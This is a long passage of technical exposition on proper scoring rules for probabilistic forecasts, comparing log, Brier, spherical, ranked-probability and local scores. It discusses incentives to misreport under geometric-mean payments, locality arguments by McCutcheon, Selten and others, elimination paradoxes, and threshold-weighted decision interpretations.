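Because the log score is proper, so is its average over many cases. The geometric mean score is the exponential of this average. Although both rank classifiers in the same order, a forecaster who wants the highest expected geometric mean should exaggerate his confidence instead of reporting honest probabilities, unless the number of cases is very large.

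Suppose the forecaster will receive his geometric mean score over $N$ independent cases as a payment and wants to make its expected value as large as possible. Since the cases are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values:

$$E[G] = \prod_{i=1}^{N}\left(\sum_k p_{ik}\, q_{ik}^{1/N}\right)$$

(Here $G$ is the geometric mean score again, not the convex function.) He can therefore choose his report for each case separately, by maximizing $\sum_k p_k q_k^{1/N}$. At the best report, moving a little probability from one class to another must make no difference, so the derivative $\frac{1}{N}\,p_k\, q_k^{1/N - 1}$ must be the same for every class. It follows that

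$$q_k \propto p_k^{\,N/(N-1)}$$

The power is always greater than 1, so it raises the probability of the most likely class. With one case, the geometric mean is the assigned probability, and the best report gives the most likely class a probability of 1. The table shows the best report for a forecaster whose belief is 0.8 in every case.

| Number of cases | Best report | Expected geometric mean if honest | Expected geometric mean with the best report |
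|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.680 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.648 | 0.680 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.624 | 0.628 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.616 |
| 100 | 0.802 | 0.607 | 0.607 |

The distortion affects every class. With two cases, a forecaster who believes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 should report 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

The geometric mean is the exponential of the average log score. Because the exponential function curves upwards, a given gain in the average log score raises the geometric mean by more than an equal loss lowers it. A forecaster who cares about the geometric mean therefore welcomes risk, and can take more of it by exaggerating. Bickel (2007) explains in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that forecasters who like risk move their reports towards 0 or 1, while those who dislike it move them towards equal probabilities. Bickel cites a calculation by Allan Murphy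 and Robert Winkler in which a risk-averse forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 and is scored by the quadratic rule does best to report about 0.64.

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) develops the theory for risk-averse people whose utility from a payment $z$ is $-e^{-\theta z}$, where a larger $\theta$ means a stronger dislike of risk. In one example, an analyst believes a project will succeed with probability 0.75 and receives $100[1 - (r - x)^2]$, where $r$ is the report and $x$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Honestly reporting 0.75 pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25, whereas reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers the 75.

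With this kind of utility, the best report under the log score is proportional to $p_k^{1/(1+\theta)}$. If $\theta = 1$, a forecaster who believes 0.8 should report 0.67. Someone who maximizes the expected geometric mean over $N$ cases behaves as if $\theta = -1/N$, which is slightly risk-seeking, and the formula again gives the exponent $N/(N-1)$.

Winkler's general remedy, published in 1969, is to pay the forecaster a proper score transformed by the inverse of their utility function. The utility function cancels its inverse, so the forecaster maximizes the proper score. The inverse of the exponential is the logarithm, so the remedy here is to pay the logarithm of the geometric mean, which is the average log score.

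This works only if the person who sets the payments knows the forecaster's attitude to risk. Liu and Saona ask which payments for a two-outcome forecast keep honesty optimal at every degree of risk aversion. Apart from reports of complete certainty, there are only two kinds: a payment that does not depend on the report, and one that gives the forecaster a fixed larger sum if the outcome he called more likely occurs and a fixed smaller sum if it does not. The second kind shows which outcome he considers more likely but not how likely he thinks it is. Rewarding the forecaster with chances of winning a fixed prize can reveal the exact probability, because he then cares only about his chance of winning.

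The same problem can affect a machine-learning model, even though it has no attitude to risk. The geometric mean and the average log score are equivalent objectives on a fixed training set, but engineers usually train networks on small random batches. Maximising the average of the batches' geometric means would push the model's probabilities towards values proportional to $p_k^{N/(N-1)}$, where $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ and $N$ is the batch size. With two classes, a true probability of 0.8 would become 0.94 in batches of two and 0.807 in batches of 32. This happens because the slope of a batch's geometric mean is the slope of its average log score multiplied by the geometric mean, so batches on which the model already does well count for more.

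Payments and training objectives should therefore use the logarithm, which should be converted to a geometric mean only for reporting. Scores that divide by a baseline computed from the test labels, such as scikit-learn's *d2_log_loss_score*, need similar care. The divisor depends on which outcomes occur, so on a small test set a forecaster paid by such a score could gain by misstating his probabilities.

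### Infinitely many proper scores

Any strictly convex function gives a strictly proper score, so there are infinitely many strictly proper scores. For a single event, *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) shows that almost any function that never decreases as the forecast rises can serve as the score when the event happens, if it is paired with a suitable score for when the event does not happen.

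A score can be proper even if it gives the forecaster the plain assigned probability $q$ when the event happens, provided it gives $q + \ln(1-q)$ when the event does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ then expects a score of $q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = p$. If he believes it is 0.8, he expects 0.478 for reporting 0.8 and 0.439 for reporting 0.9.

Proper scores also differ in how much they reward a forecaster for gathering information. In another of Liu and Saona's examples, success and failure are equally likely at first, and an analyst can pay for research that will move the probability of success to either 0.75 or 0.25. Payments must lie between 0 and 1, and the analyst is indifferent to risk. If he receives $1 - (r-x)^2$, the research raises his expected payment from 0.75 to 0.8125, so he will spend at most 0.0625 on it. If he receives 1 when the outcome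 he names as likelier occurs and 0 otherwise, the research raises his expected payment from 0.5 to 0.75, so he will spend up to 0.25. The second rule gives him four times the incentive to do the research, although it is not strictly proper.

When no forecaster is exactly right, proper scores can also rank the forecasters differently. Waghmare and Ziegel note that this is unavoidable, even with unlimited data. For an event with probability 0.95, the log and Brier scores ranked forecasts of 0.85 and 0.999 in opposite orders, and the spherical score gives the same ranking as the Brier score. All three rank the true probability first, which is all that properness requires. Singling out the log score takes a further condition, such as that the score depend only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred.

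## Scoring only the probability given to what happened

A score is local if it depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The log score is local, but the Brier and spherical scores also use the probabilities given to the other outcomes. On the fox photograph, classifier A gave a total of 0.9 to the wrong animals. Splitting this evenly between them would have improved its Brier score from 1.34 to 1.215 but left its log score unchanged.

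When there are three or more classes, the logarithm is the only smooth score that is both local and proper. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, proved this while studying tests in which students give a probability to each possible answer. For questions with two possible answers, they found an almost unlimited number of proper scores.

### Why three classes force the logarithm

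Let the score be $f(q_k)$, where $q_k$ is the probability reported for the class that turns out to be true. Suppose a forecaster believes that three classes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and considers moving a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ of his reported probability from the 0.6 class to the 0.3 class. He loses $\varepsilon f'(0.6)$ if the 0.6 class is true and gains $\varepsilon f'(0.3)$ if the 0.3 class is true, so his expected score changes by

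$$\varepsilon\,\bigl[\,0.3\,f'(0.3) - 0.6\,f'(0.6)\,\bigr]$$

If the bracket is not zero, he can gain by moving probability in one direction or the other. Honest reporting is therefore best only if the bracket is zero. The same holds for any beliefs, so

$$p_1 f'(p_1) = p_2 f'(p_2)$$

With three classes, $p_1$ and $p_2$ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1, because the remaining class takes up the rest. The numbers 0.8 and 0.7 add up to more than 1, but each can be paired with 0.1, so $0.8f'(0.8) = 0.1f'(0.1) = 0.7f'(0.7)$. Hence $p f'(p)$ has the same value $c$ everywhere between 0 and 1, and

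$$f'(p) = \frac{c}{p} \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(p) = c\ln p + d$$

The constant $c$ must be positive, because with a negative $c$ reporting one's true probabilities would give the worst expected score. The constant $d$ does not affect which report is best. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces*, allow $d$ to differ between classes, so that every forecaster receives the same bonus whenever, for example, a fox appears. This bonus cancels when two forecasters are compared on the same cases.

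### Two classes, jumps and densities

With two classes, $p$ can only be paired with $1-p$, and the condition shrinks to

$$p f'(p) = (1-p) f'(1-p)$$

One can choose the slope of $f$ almost freely below one half, and the condition then fixes it above one half. For the Brier score, counting only one of the two squares and reversing the sign, $f(p) = -(1-p)^2$. This gives $p f'(p) = 2p(1-p)$, which is the same at $p$ and $1-p$, as the condition requires. The Brier score is also local with two classes, because the probability of the wrong class is $1-p$. Locality therefore gives no reason to prefer the log score for two-class forecasts such as rain, spam or recovery.

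An appendix to *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) mistakenly infers the logarithm from the two-class condition alone, which the Brier score also satisfies. The conclusion still holds because the appendix also requires the scores for the stages of a question to add up, apart from a constant, to the score for the whole question. For a continuous score, that requirement alone implies the logarithm.

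The proof above assumes that $f$ is smooth. *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) shows that this assumption is unnecessary if the score always improves as the assigned probability rises and honesty is strictly best. The full proof is long, but the reason the score cannot jump is simple. Suppose it jumped by $J$ at probability $x$. A forecaster who believes that a class has probability $x$ could gain about $xJ$ on average by reporting slightly more than $x$. He must then report slightly less than he believes for another class, with probability $y$. Honesty stays best only if he loses at least as much there, so the score must also jump at $y$, by at least $xJ/y$. With three classes, $y$ can be any number below $1-x$, and no score can jump by that much at every point of an interval.

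With two classes, $y$ can only be $1-x$, so jumps can come in pairs. In McCutcheon's example, the forecaster's penalty is $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability he gave to what happened, plus an extra 3 if $p$ is below one third, 1 if it is between one third and two thirds, and 0 above that. These jumps never reward a dishonest report. For example, if he believes the probability of a cat is 0.8, he expects an extra penalty of 0.6 for reporting any probability of a cat above two thirds, 1 for one in the middle and 2.4 for one below a third.

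A forecast of a continuous quantity such as temperature is a density, a curve whose height shows how much probability lies around each value. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, asked how a scientist should choose an experiment without a clear idea of what its results are worth. One answer is to choose the experiment with the greatest expected information. Bernardo showed that this is a special case of maximizing expected utility, in which the utility function must be local. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Bernardo with the result that the logarithm is the only differentiable proper score that uses the density only at the observed value. The two-class exception does not arise here, because a continuous quantity has infinitely many possible values.

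Locality needs its own defence, because a uniqueness theorem is only as persuasive as its premises, and other premises lead to a different score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of requirements, one by Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew and the other by Marcello D'Agostino and Corrado Sinigaglia, that each single out the Brier score.

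### Accuracy and evidence

McCutcheon's first defence is that a score should agree with the evidence. If a fox appears, the strength of the evidence for one forecaster over another is the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities they gave to fox. Suppose one forecaster gives fox 0.1, dog 0.7 and cat 0.2, and another gives 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. The Bayes factor is 1, so the fox is not evidence for one over the other, but the second forecast is more accurate under the Brier score. If a score must always rank forecasts by how strongly the outcome supports them, it can depend only on the probability given to the outcome.

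An anonymous referee objected that this reasoning applies only to forecasts that might be right. If only two sets of chances are possible, (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), then no outcome can support the forecast (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), so evidence cannot determine its score. McCutcheon replies that a score depends on the forecast and the outcome, not on what the scorer already knows. Someone with different background knowledge would regard (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) as possible, and the score has to be the same for both people.

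The reply is sound, but the argument still assumes that accuracy and support are the same thing. The economist Reinhard Selten, who defended the Brier score in 1998, acknowledged that the log score is closely connected with maximum likelihood but still called it "not really recommendable". The assumption, like the Bayesian case for the log score, is weakest when no forecaster is exactly right.

### A die that nobody rolled

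McCutcheon's other defence, which does not rely on the idea of support, uses a coin and a die that may both be biased. Someone tosses the coin. If it lands heads, the experiment ends. If it lands tails, they roll the die and note whether it shows a six. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy thinks the die has a one in three chance of showing a six, and Beatrice thinks it has an even chance. Amy's forecast for heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six is therefore (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and Beatrice's is (0.7, 0.15, 0.15).

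| Outcome | Amy's Brier score | Beatrice's Brier score | Amy's log score | Beatrice's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.140 | 0.135 | −0.357 | −0.357 |
| Tails, six | 1.340 | 1.235 | −2.303 | −1.897 |
| Tails, no six | 1.140 | 1.235 | −1.609 | −1.897 |

If the coin lands heads, Beatrice gets a better Brier score than Amy, although they agreed about the coin and nobody rolled the die. The difference comes only from their opinions about the die, and Amy's is more reasonable because her estimate is closer to a fair die's one-in-six chance of showing a six.

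If Amy's probabilities are exactly right, her expected Brier score is 0.46 and Beatrice's is 0.465, so Amy comes out ahead in the long run, as she would under any proper score. A defender of the Brier score could therefore argue that the 0.005 difference on heads is part of a balanced set of penalties. But after ten heads in a row, Beatrice would lead by a total of 0.05 without any evidence about the die, while the two log scores would be equal. On a small test set, a non-local score adds differences like this to those the outcomes justify.

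Locality also has a practical benefit when a forecast covers many events at once. A knockout tournament with 64 competitors has 63 contests and 2<sup>63</sup> possible sets of results. The log score requires only the probability given to the set of results that occurred. The forecaster can give probabilities for each round after seeing the results of the previous one, and the log scores for the 63 contests add up to the score for the whole tournament. The Brier score for the whole tournament requires a probability for every possible set of results.

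Adding the Brier scores of the separate contests gives a different score and can reverse a ranking. McCutcheon's example concerns rain in New York and Tokyo, which two forecasters treat as independent. One gives rain a probability of 1/2 in both cities, and the other gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. It rains in both cities.

| | Forecaster who says 1/2, 1/2 | Forecaster who says 1/3, 4/5 |
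|---|---|---|
| Brier score, one square per city, added | 0.500 | 0.484 |
| Brier score over the four combinations | 0.750 | 0.844 |
| Log score, by either method | −1.386 | −1.322 |

### Ruling out a class

The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis raised a different problem for the Brier score. Suppose a classifier gives fox 0.1, dog 0.45 and cat 0.45, and the animal is a fox. A closer look at the photograph then rules out cat but doesn't help decide between dog and fox. The probability of fox rises to 0.18 and that of dog to 0.82, which keeps the ratio between them the same.

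| | Fox, dog, cat | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Spherical score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.1, 0.45, 0.45 | 1.215 | −2.303 | 0.155 |
| After | 0.18, 0.82, 0 | 1.339 | −1.705 | 0.217 |

The classifier has eliminated a wrong answer and nearly doubled the probability of the right one, yet its Brier score is worse.

Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, extend this to a detective or scientist who eliminates false hypotheses one by one. At the start, each false hypothesis is three times as probable as the true one. The Brier score worsens from 1.03 with ten false hypotheses left to 1.05 with five, 1.10 with two and 1.125 with one. It improves only when the last false hypothesis is eliminated, although the probability of the truth rises at every step, from 0.03 to 0.25 and then to 1.

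Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, argue that such cases are common in the history of science. In 1887 the Michelson–Morley experiment ruled out a stationary ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, but it did not distinguish between the false theory that the Earth drags the ether along and the true one that there is no ether. If a physicist began with probabilities of 0.04 for no ether and 0.48 for each of the other two hypotheses, the result worsened his Brier score from 1.38 to 1.70. These starting probabilities are invented, but the score worsens for a wide range of them. It improves if the three hypotheses start out equally probable, as in their example of William Harvey's experiments on the circulation of the blood, where it goes from 0.67 to 0.5.

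One reply is that the new evidence improves the *expected* Brier score. In the fox example, the expected score under the classifier's own probabilities is 0.585 before it learns whether the animal is a cat and 0.164 afterwards, averaged over both answers. On this view, learning the answer was a good move with an unlucky result. Lewis and colleagues think it strange to call the Michelson–Morley result bad luck for the physicists who believed it.

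Another reply is that the worse score is correct because the classifier has become much surer of a wrong answer. The philosopher Jeffrey Dunn criticizes the elimination argument partly on this ground in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* (2019). Lewis and colleagues answer with a case in which nobody becomes sure of anything false. A scientist in 1999 gives probability 0.45 to the truth, that autism has environmental causes but the measles vaccine is not one of them, 0.5 to there being no environmental causes, and 0.05 to the vaccine being a cause. Ruling out the vaccine raises the first probability to 0.47 and the second to 0.53, and the Brier score still worsens slightly, from 0.555 to 0.562.

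The elimination cases count against the Brier score, but they don't establish locality, because the spherical score also passes the test and is not local. Lewis and Fallis are willing to accept that moving from (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/7, 6/7, 0) makes a forecast less accurate when the first hypothesis is true, whereas a local score would not change. They object only to how heavily the Brier score penalizes the concentration.

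The log score passes only if one applies it to all the classes at once. Philosophers who want to prove that beliefs must obey the laws of probability often score each class as a separate yes-or-no question and add up the results. When the log score is used this way and the first class is true, moving from (1/13, 6/13, 6/13) to (1/7, 6/7, 0) raises the total loss from 3.80 to 3.89. Lewis and colleagues mention in a footnote that their counterexamples do not apply to the ordinary log score, but they do not discuss McCutcheon's arguments for locality.

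### Joyce's pill

The philosopher James Joyce has defended convexity, a condition that no local score can satisfy with three or more classes. It requires the average of two different forecasts to score better than the two forecasts do on average. Amy's forecast was (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). If a score treats the classes alike, the forecast with the last two probabilities swapped, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), must do equally well when the coin lands heads. The average of the two is Beatrice's forecast, (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), so convexity requires Beatrice to beat Amy on heads, even though both gave heads a probability of 0.7.

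Joyce (2009), in *Accuracy and Coherence*, supports convexity with a thought experiment. An urn holds nine white balls and one black one, and a woman gives black a probability of 0.1. We see that the ball drawn is black but can't tell her. Joyce asks whether we should advise her to take a pill that is equally likely to raise or lower her probability for black by 0.01. Under a convex score, the pill does more harm than good on average, but under the spherical score, which is concave at that point, it helps slightly. Joyce thinks a good score should not reward random changes of opinion, but he ends by treating convexity as an "optional constraint".

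McCutcheon agrees that the pill is bad and points out that it worsens the log score. The average of ln 0.09 and ln 0.11 is −2.308, which is worse than ln 0.1, or −2.303. This is again because the probabilities of independent events multiply. Assigning 0.09 and 0.11 to two independent events that both happen gives the pair a probability of 0.0099, while assigning 0.1 to each gives 0.01.

With three classes, a pill can leave the probability of the true class unchanged and shift probability between the two false ones. The log score stays the same, which violates convexity. McCutcheon sees nothing wrong with this, because Joyce objected to a random process that is as likely to move someone away from the truth as towards it, and this pill does neither.

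The log score gives no one a reason to take such a pill, either. Beatrice does not know in advance which outcome will occur. If the coin lands tails and the die shows a six, the pill will have changed the probability she gave that outcome from 0.15 to 0.1 or 0.2, and her average log score falls from −1.897 to −1.956. The shuffling lowers her average score when one of the shuffled classes occurs and does not affect it when the coin lands heads.

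### When a near miss should count

Locality is harder to defend when the classes have an order. For example, doctors grade diabetic eye disease from healthy to severe. If a patient is healthy, giving a high probability to the mildest disease is a smaller mistake than giving the same probability to the most severe. Neither the log score nor the Brier score can reflect this difference, since the Brier score uses all the probabilities but ignores the order of the classes.

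Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, recommends the ranked probability score, which weather forecasters have long used. For $K$ grades it is

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}(P_i - Y_i)^2$$

where $P_i$ is the forecast probability that the grade is $i$ or lower, and $Y_i$ is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better. The score is proper, and it amounts to an average of Brier scores for the questions "is it grade 1?", "is it grade 2 or lower?" and so on. In the table the true grade is 1.

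| Forecast for grades 1, 2, 3 | Log score | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75, 0 | −1.386 | 1.125 | 0.281 |
| 0.25, 0, 0.75 | −1.386 | 1.125 | 0.563 |

The order of the grades also affects the elimination argument. If a forecast gives 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 to the three grades and the true grade is 1, ruling out grade 3 improves the ranked probability score from 0.506 to 0.335. Ruling out grade 2 worsens it to 0.669, because most of the probability on grade 2, a near miss, moves to grade 3, a more serious error. Dunn makes the same point about scientific hypotheses, some of which are closer to the truth than others. Lewis and Fallis reply that their principle concerns only accuracy, not closeness to the truth.

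The ranked probability score, for which lower is better, can favor a forecast that gives the true grade less probability. If the true grade is 2, the forecast (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) scores 0.09 and the forecast (0.45, 0.5, 0.05) scores 0.1025. Galdran proposes fixing this by summing the absolute differences $|P_i - Y_i|$ and squaring the total, but the change makes the score improper. A forecaster who thinks all three grades equally likely expects a penalty of 0.204 if he says so, and 0.167 if he claims to be certain of grade 2.

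Galdran tested the scores on heart scans with three grades and retinal photographs with five. He removed the images with the worst scores step by step and measured how quickly the agreement between the network's grades and the correct ones improved. Agreement improved faster with the ranked probability score than with the log or Brier score on both sets. Part of this advantage comes from the test itself, since the measure of agreement, like the ranked probability score, penalizes distant errors more heavily.

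When the classes are ordered, there is a reason to use a score that isn't local, but it can still be logarithmic. Instead of averaging Brier scores for the questions "is it grade 1?" and "is it grade 2 or lower?", one can add log scores for the same questions. The resulting score is proper, and in the table it is −1.386 for the near miss and −2.773 for the distant one. Whether to use a local score depends on whether the distance between classes matters to the people who use the forecasts. Cats, dogs and foxes usually have no natural order.

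### Scores that use neighbouring outcomes

Dawid and colleagues also study a weaker form of locality, in which the score may depend only on the probabilities of the outcome that occurred and its neighbours. For counts such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, the natural neighbours are the numbers directly above and below. Many proper scores satisfy this condition, and the ones that Dawid and colleagues construct use only the ratios between neighbouring probabilities.

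The advantage is that one can compute such a score without making the probabilities sum to 1, which is sometimes the hardest part of the calculation. They give the example of estimating how many fish live in a lake. Someone catches a fish, tags it and throws it back, and repeats this $c$ times. The number of times each fish is caught roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\theta = c/N$, where $N$ is the unknown number of fish. Nobody can count the fish that were never caught, so the fit has to use only counts of 1 or more. This complicates the total probability, and the maximum likelihood estimate has no explicit formula. A neighbour-based score gives a simple one,

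$$\theta = \frac{c - f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of different fish caught and $f_1$ the number caught exactly once. If 100 catches produce 60 different fish, 30 of them once only, then $\theta$ is 70/60, and the lake holds about 86 fish. Maximum likelihood gives about 89.

For densities, Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, let the score depend on the slope of the curve at the observed value, on how fast the slope changes there, and so on. They found proper scores of this kind whose highest derivative is the second, the fourth or any other even one, but none that stop at an odd one. The best known is the Hyvärinen score,

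$$\frac{q''(x)}{q(x)} - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q'(x)}{q(x)}\right)^2$$

where $q$ is the forecast density and $x$ the observed value. Lower is better. Multiplying $q$ by a constant changes nothing, so the area under the curve need not be 1. Statisticians use scores of this family to fit models whose total probability is hard to compute, and *Generalised Score Matching on Convex Domains* (2026) is a recent example.

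A score that ignores the overall scale of the probabilities can miss large differences between forecasters. Suppose two forecasters expect a value close to either 0 or 100. One gives probability 0.9 to the neighbourhood of 0 and the other gives it 0.1, but their curves have the same shape around each value. If the value turns out to be 0, their Hyvärinen scores are practically identical, because the two curves differ there only by a constant factor. Their log scores differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. The same happens when a score uses the ratio between neighbouring grades. If the true grade is 1, the forecasts (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) get the same score from the ratio of grade 2 to grade 1, which is 3 in both, although the second forecast gave the true grade twice the probability.

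## Near-zero probabilities and the choice between the log score and the Brier score

The main objection to the geometric mean score is that a single zero on a true class reduces it to zero. Very small probabilities have a milder effect of the same kind. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a probability of 0.01 and another gave it 0.0001. Their log losses are 6.6 and 13.3 bits, so the second forecaster's penalty is twice the first's. Their squared errors are 0.980 and 0.9998, which are almost the same, and a forecast of zero would have had a squared error of 1. (For forecasts of two outcomes, this section counts only one of the two squares in the Brier score, so that it runs from 0 to 1.)

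### Selten's objection

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, complained that the log score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give probability zero to something that is merely very improbable. He called a score hypersensitive if two forecasts can be arbitrarily close while the expected loss from reporting one when the other is true is arbitrarily large. If an event has probability 0.001 and the forecast is 10<sup>−1,000,000</sup>, the two numbers differ by less than 0.001, but the expected loss is about 2,300 nats per case. Selten's practical worry was that a theory seldom gives good reason to specify 10<sup>−5</sup> rather than 10<sup>−10</sup>. If the event happens, that arbitrary choice changes the score by 16.6 bits, which may decide which of two theories looks better.

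McCutcheon replies that a forecast must be extreme to receive a large penalty. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a one-in-a-trillion chance, the penalty is only about 40 bits. Someone who really gave an outcome probability zero would accept bets against it at any odds and keep losing them, so McCutcheon finds an infinite penalty reasonable.

McCutcheon addresses hypersensitivity with the example of a fair coin that has a third outcome, "other", which covers landing on its edge or flying off into space. Suppose the true probability of "other" is 10<sup>−5</sup>. A forecaster who says 10<sup>−10</sup> loses an average of 0.00015 bits per toss, and one who says 10<sup>−50</sup> loses 0.0015. The average loss becomes large only for absurd forecasts, such as a decimal point followed by a billion zeros. When a question has a huge number of improbable outcomes, forecasters usually have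 reasons for their tiny probabilities. In a 64-competitor tournament, for example, the probability of each possible set of results is a product of ordinary probabilities for single contests.

These averages describe the long run, but people compare forecasters on finite test sets. In 1,000 tosses, "other" has a 1% chance of occurring. If it does, the evidence favours the forecaster who said 10<sup>−5</sup> over the one who said 10<sup>−10</sup> by 100,000 to 1. This result is fair to a forecaster who meant the number but harsh on a classifier whose formula produced it unchecked, although an unchecked claim of near-certainty is also a fault that a user would want to know about.

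Selten supports the quadratic score with four axioms that only it satisfies, apart from a change of scale. Three require that the order of the classes make no difference, that adding a class to which the forecaster gives probability zero change nothing, and that honest reports have the best expected score. The log score satisfies these three but not the fourth, neutrality, which requires that the expected loss in score from reporting $p$ when $q$ is true equal the loss from reporting $q$ when $p$ is true. Selten argues that if one of two theories is right and nobody knows which, it is only fair to treat both alike.

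The log score fails this test. Predicting 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 adds 0.154 nats to the expected log loss, while predicting 0.7 when the true probability is 0.9 adds 0.116. The relative gap is wider for rare events. Predicting 0.0001 when the true probability is 0.01 adds 0.036 nats, and the opposite mistake adds 0.0095. The squared error is the same in both directions.

McCutcheon argues against neutrality with two independent events, A with a true probability of 1/4 and B with 1/2. One forecaster wrongly says 1/2 for A and is right about B. The other wrongly says 1/4 for B and is right about A. Neutrality requires a score to penalize these two mistakes equally. But when the forecasters are scored on the four combinations of A and B, summing all four squared errors, their expected Brier scores are 0.750 and 0.766. Under the log score, their mistakes add 0.131 and 0.144 to the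 expected loss, whether one scores the single events or the combinations.

The example shows that the Brier score is inconsistent across ways of dividing up a question, but it does not refute the axiom, which still holds for the four-way question on its own. McCutcheon's extra premise is that correctly predicting an independent event should not add to the penalty for an error. People who want scores to add up across questions will accept that premise, but others don't have to.

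### Decisions at different thresholds

Whether it is worse to underestimate a rare event than to overestimate it depends on what people do with the forecast. For example, councils use frost forecasts to decide whether to grit their roads, and each council has a ratio $c$ of gritting cost to frost loss. The Brier score corresponds to a population of councils in which all values of $c$ are equally common, and the log loss to one in which the number of councils with ratio $c$ is proportional to $1/(c(1-c))$.

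The two scores are in fact the total cost of the councils' mistakes. Take the loss from frozen roads as 1, and suppose all the councils use the same forecast, $q$. If frost comes, every council with a ratio above $q$ has failed to grit and lost $1-c$ more than it needed to. If it does not, every council with a ratio below $q$ has wasted $c$. Writing $w(c)$ for the weight of the councils with ratio $c$, the total cost of their mistakes is

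$$\int_q^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc \;\text{ if frost comes}, \qquad \int_0^q c\,w(c)\,dc \;\text{ if not.}$$

If every ratio $c$ gets the same weight, $w(c) = 2$, the integrals are $(1-q)^2$ and $q^2$, which give the Brier score. If $w(c) = 1/(c(1-c))$, they are $-\ln q$ and $-\ln(1-q)$, which give the log loss. Dimitriadis and colleagues give the general result, which Mark Schervish studied in 1989. Apart from technical exceptions, every proper score for two outcomes is a weighted mix of the losses from yes-or-no decisions at different thresholds.

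Choosing between the log score and the Brier score for two-outcome forecasts therefore means choosing how much weight to give each decision. The forecasts of 0.01 and 0.0001 lead to different actions only for councils with ratios between those two numbers. These are about 1% of all councils under the Brier score's weights, but under the log score's weights they are about as numerous as councils with ratios between 0.01 and one half. The log score's weights also put infinitely many councils below any positive ratio, which is why a forecast of zero has an infinite penalty when the event happens.

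Other weights lie between these two. Dimitriadis and colleagues mention a family, proposed by Andreas Buja and colleagues in 2005, whose weights follow a beta distribution. One member has weights of $1/\sqrt{c(1-c)}$. The table gives the penalty when the event happens, as a multiple of the penalty for a forecast of 0.5.

| Forecast for the event that happens | Log score | Weights of $1/\sqrt{c(1-c)}$ | Brier score |
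|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 3.33 | 3.24 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 4.80 | 3.92 |
| 0.0001 | 13.29 | 5.43 | 4.00 |
| 0 | infinite | 5.50 | 4 |

Down to a forecast of 0.1 the three scores nearly agree, and below that they separate quickly.

Users who cannot settle on weights can compare forecasters at every threshold. A Murphy curve plots a forecaster's average loss against the threshold $c$. If one forecaster's curve lies below another's everywhere, that forecaster is better under every proper score. In the solar flare forecasts, the curve for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) lies below the Korean agency's, so NOAA's forecasts are better for any use. Neither the Korean nor the Dublin forecasts are better at every threshold. The Brier score favors the Korean agency, with 0.184 against Dublin's 0.193, even though the Korean agency's log loss is infinite.

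This account covers only two outcomes. With more classes, a decision can depend on several probabilities at once, so a single threshold no longer describes it.

### Errors on either side of the truth

The weights also explain a difference that does not involve extreme probabilities. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) compares how common scores rank two forecasts that miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions. When 70% of pictures show cats, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 are both off by 0.2, and their expected Brier scores are equal. The log score ranks 0.5 higher because its expected loss is 0.119 bits per picture above the minimum, compared with 0.222 for 0.9. Machete proved that with two outcomes the log score always ranks the less extreme of two such forecasts higher, while the spherical score ranks the more extreme one higher.

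The forecast of 0.5 leads users with decision thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7 to the wrong choice, and the forecast of 0.9 does the same for users with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9. The mistakes in the two groups are equally harmful, but the log score gives more weight to thresholds near 1 than to those near 0.5.

A forecast can be closer to the truth and still get a worse log score. Machete showed that the log and Brier scores rank two forecasts differently when one errs towards the extreme by slightly less than the other errs towards caution. In the cat example, this happens for any forecast between about 0.86 and 0.9 when the rival says 0.5. Because both scores are proper, a forecaster still has no reason to shade an honest 0.7 towards 0.5. The disagreement matters when someone has to choose between forecasters who are both wrong.

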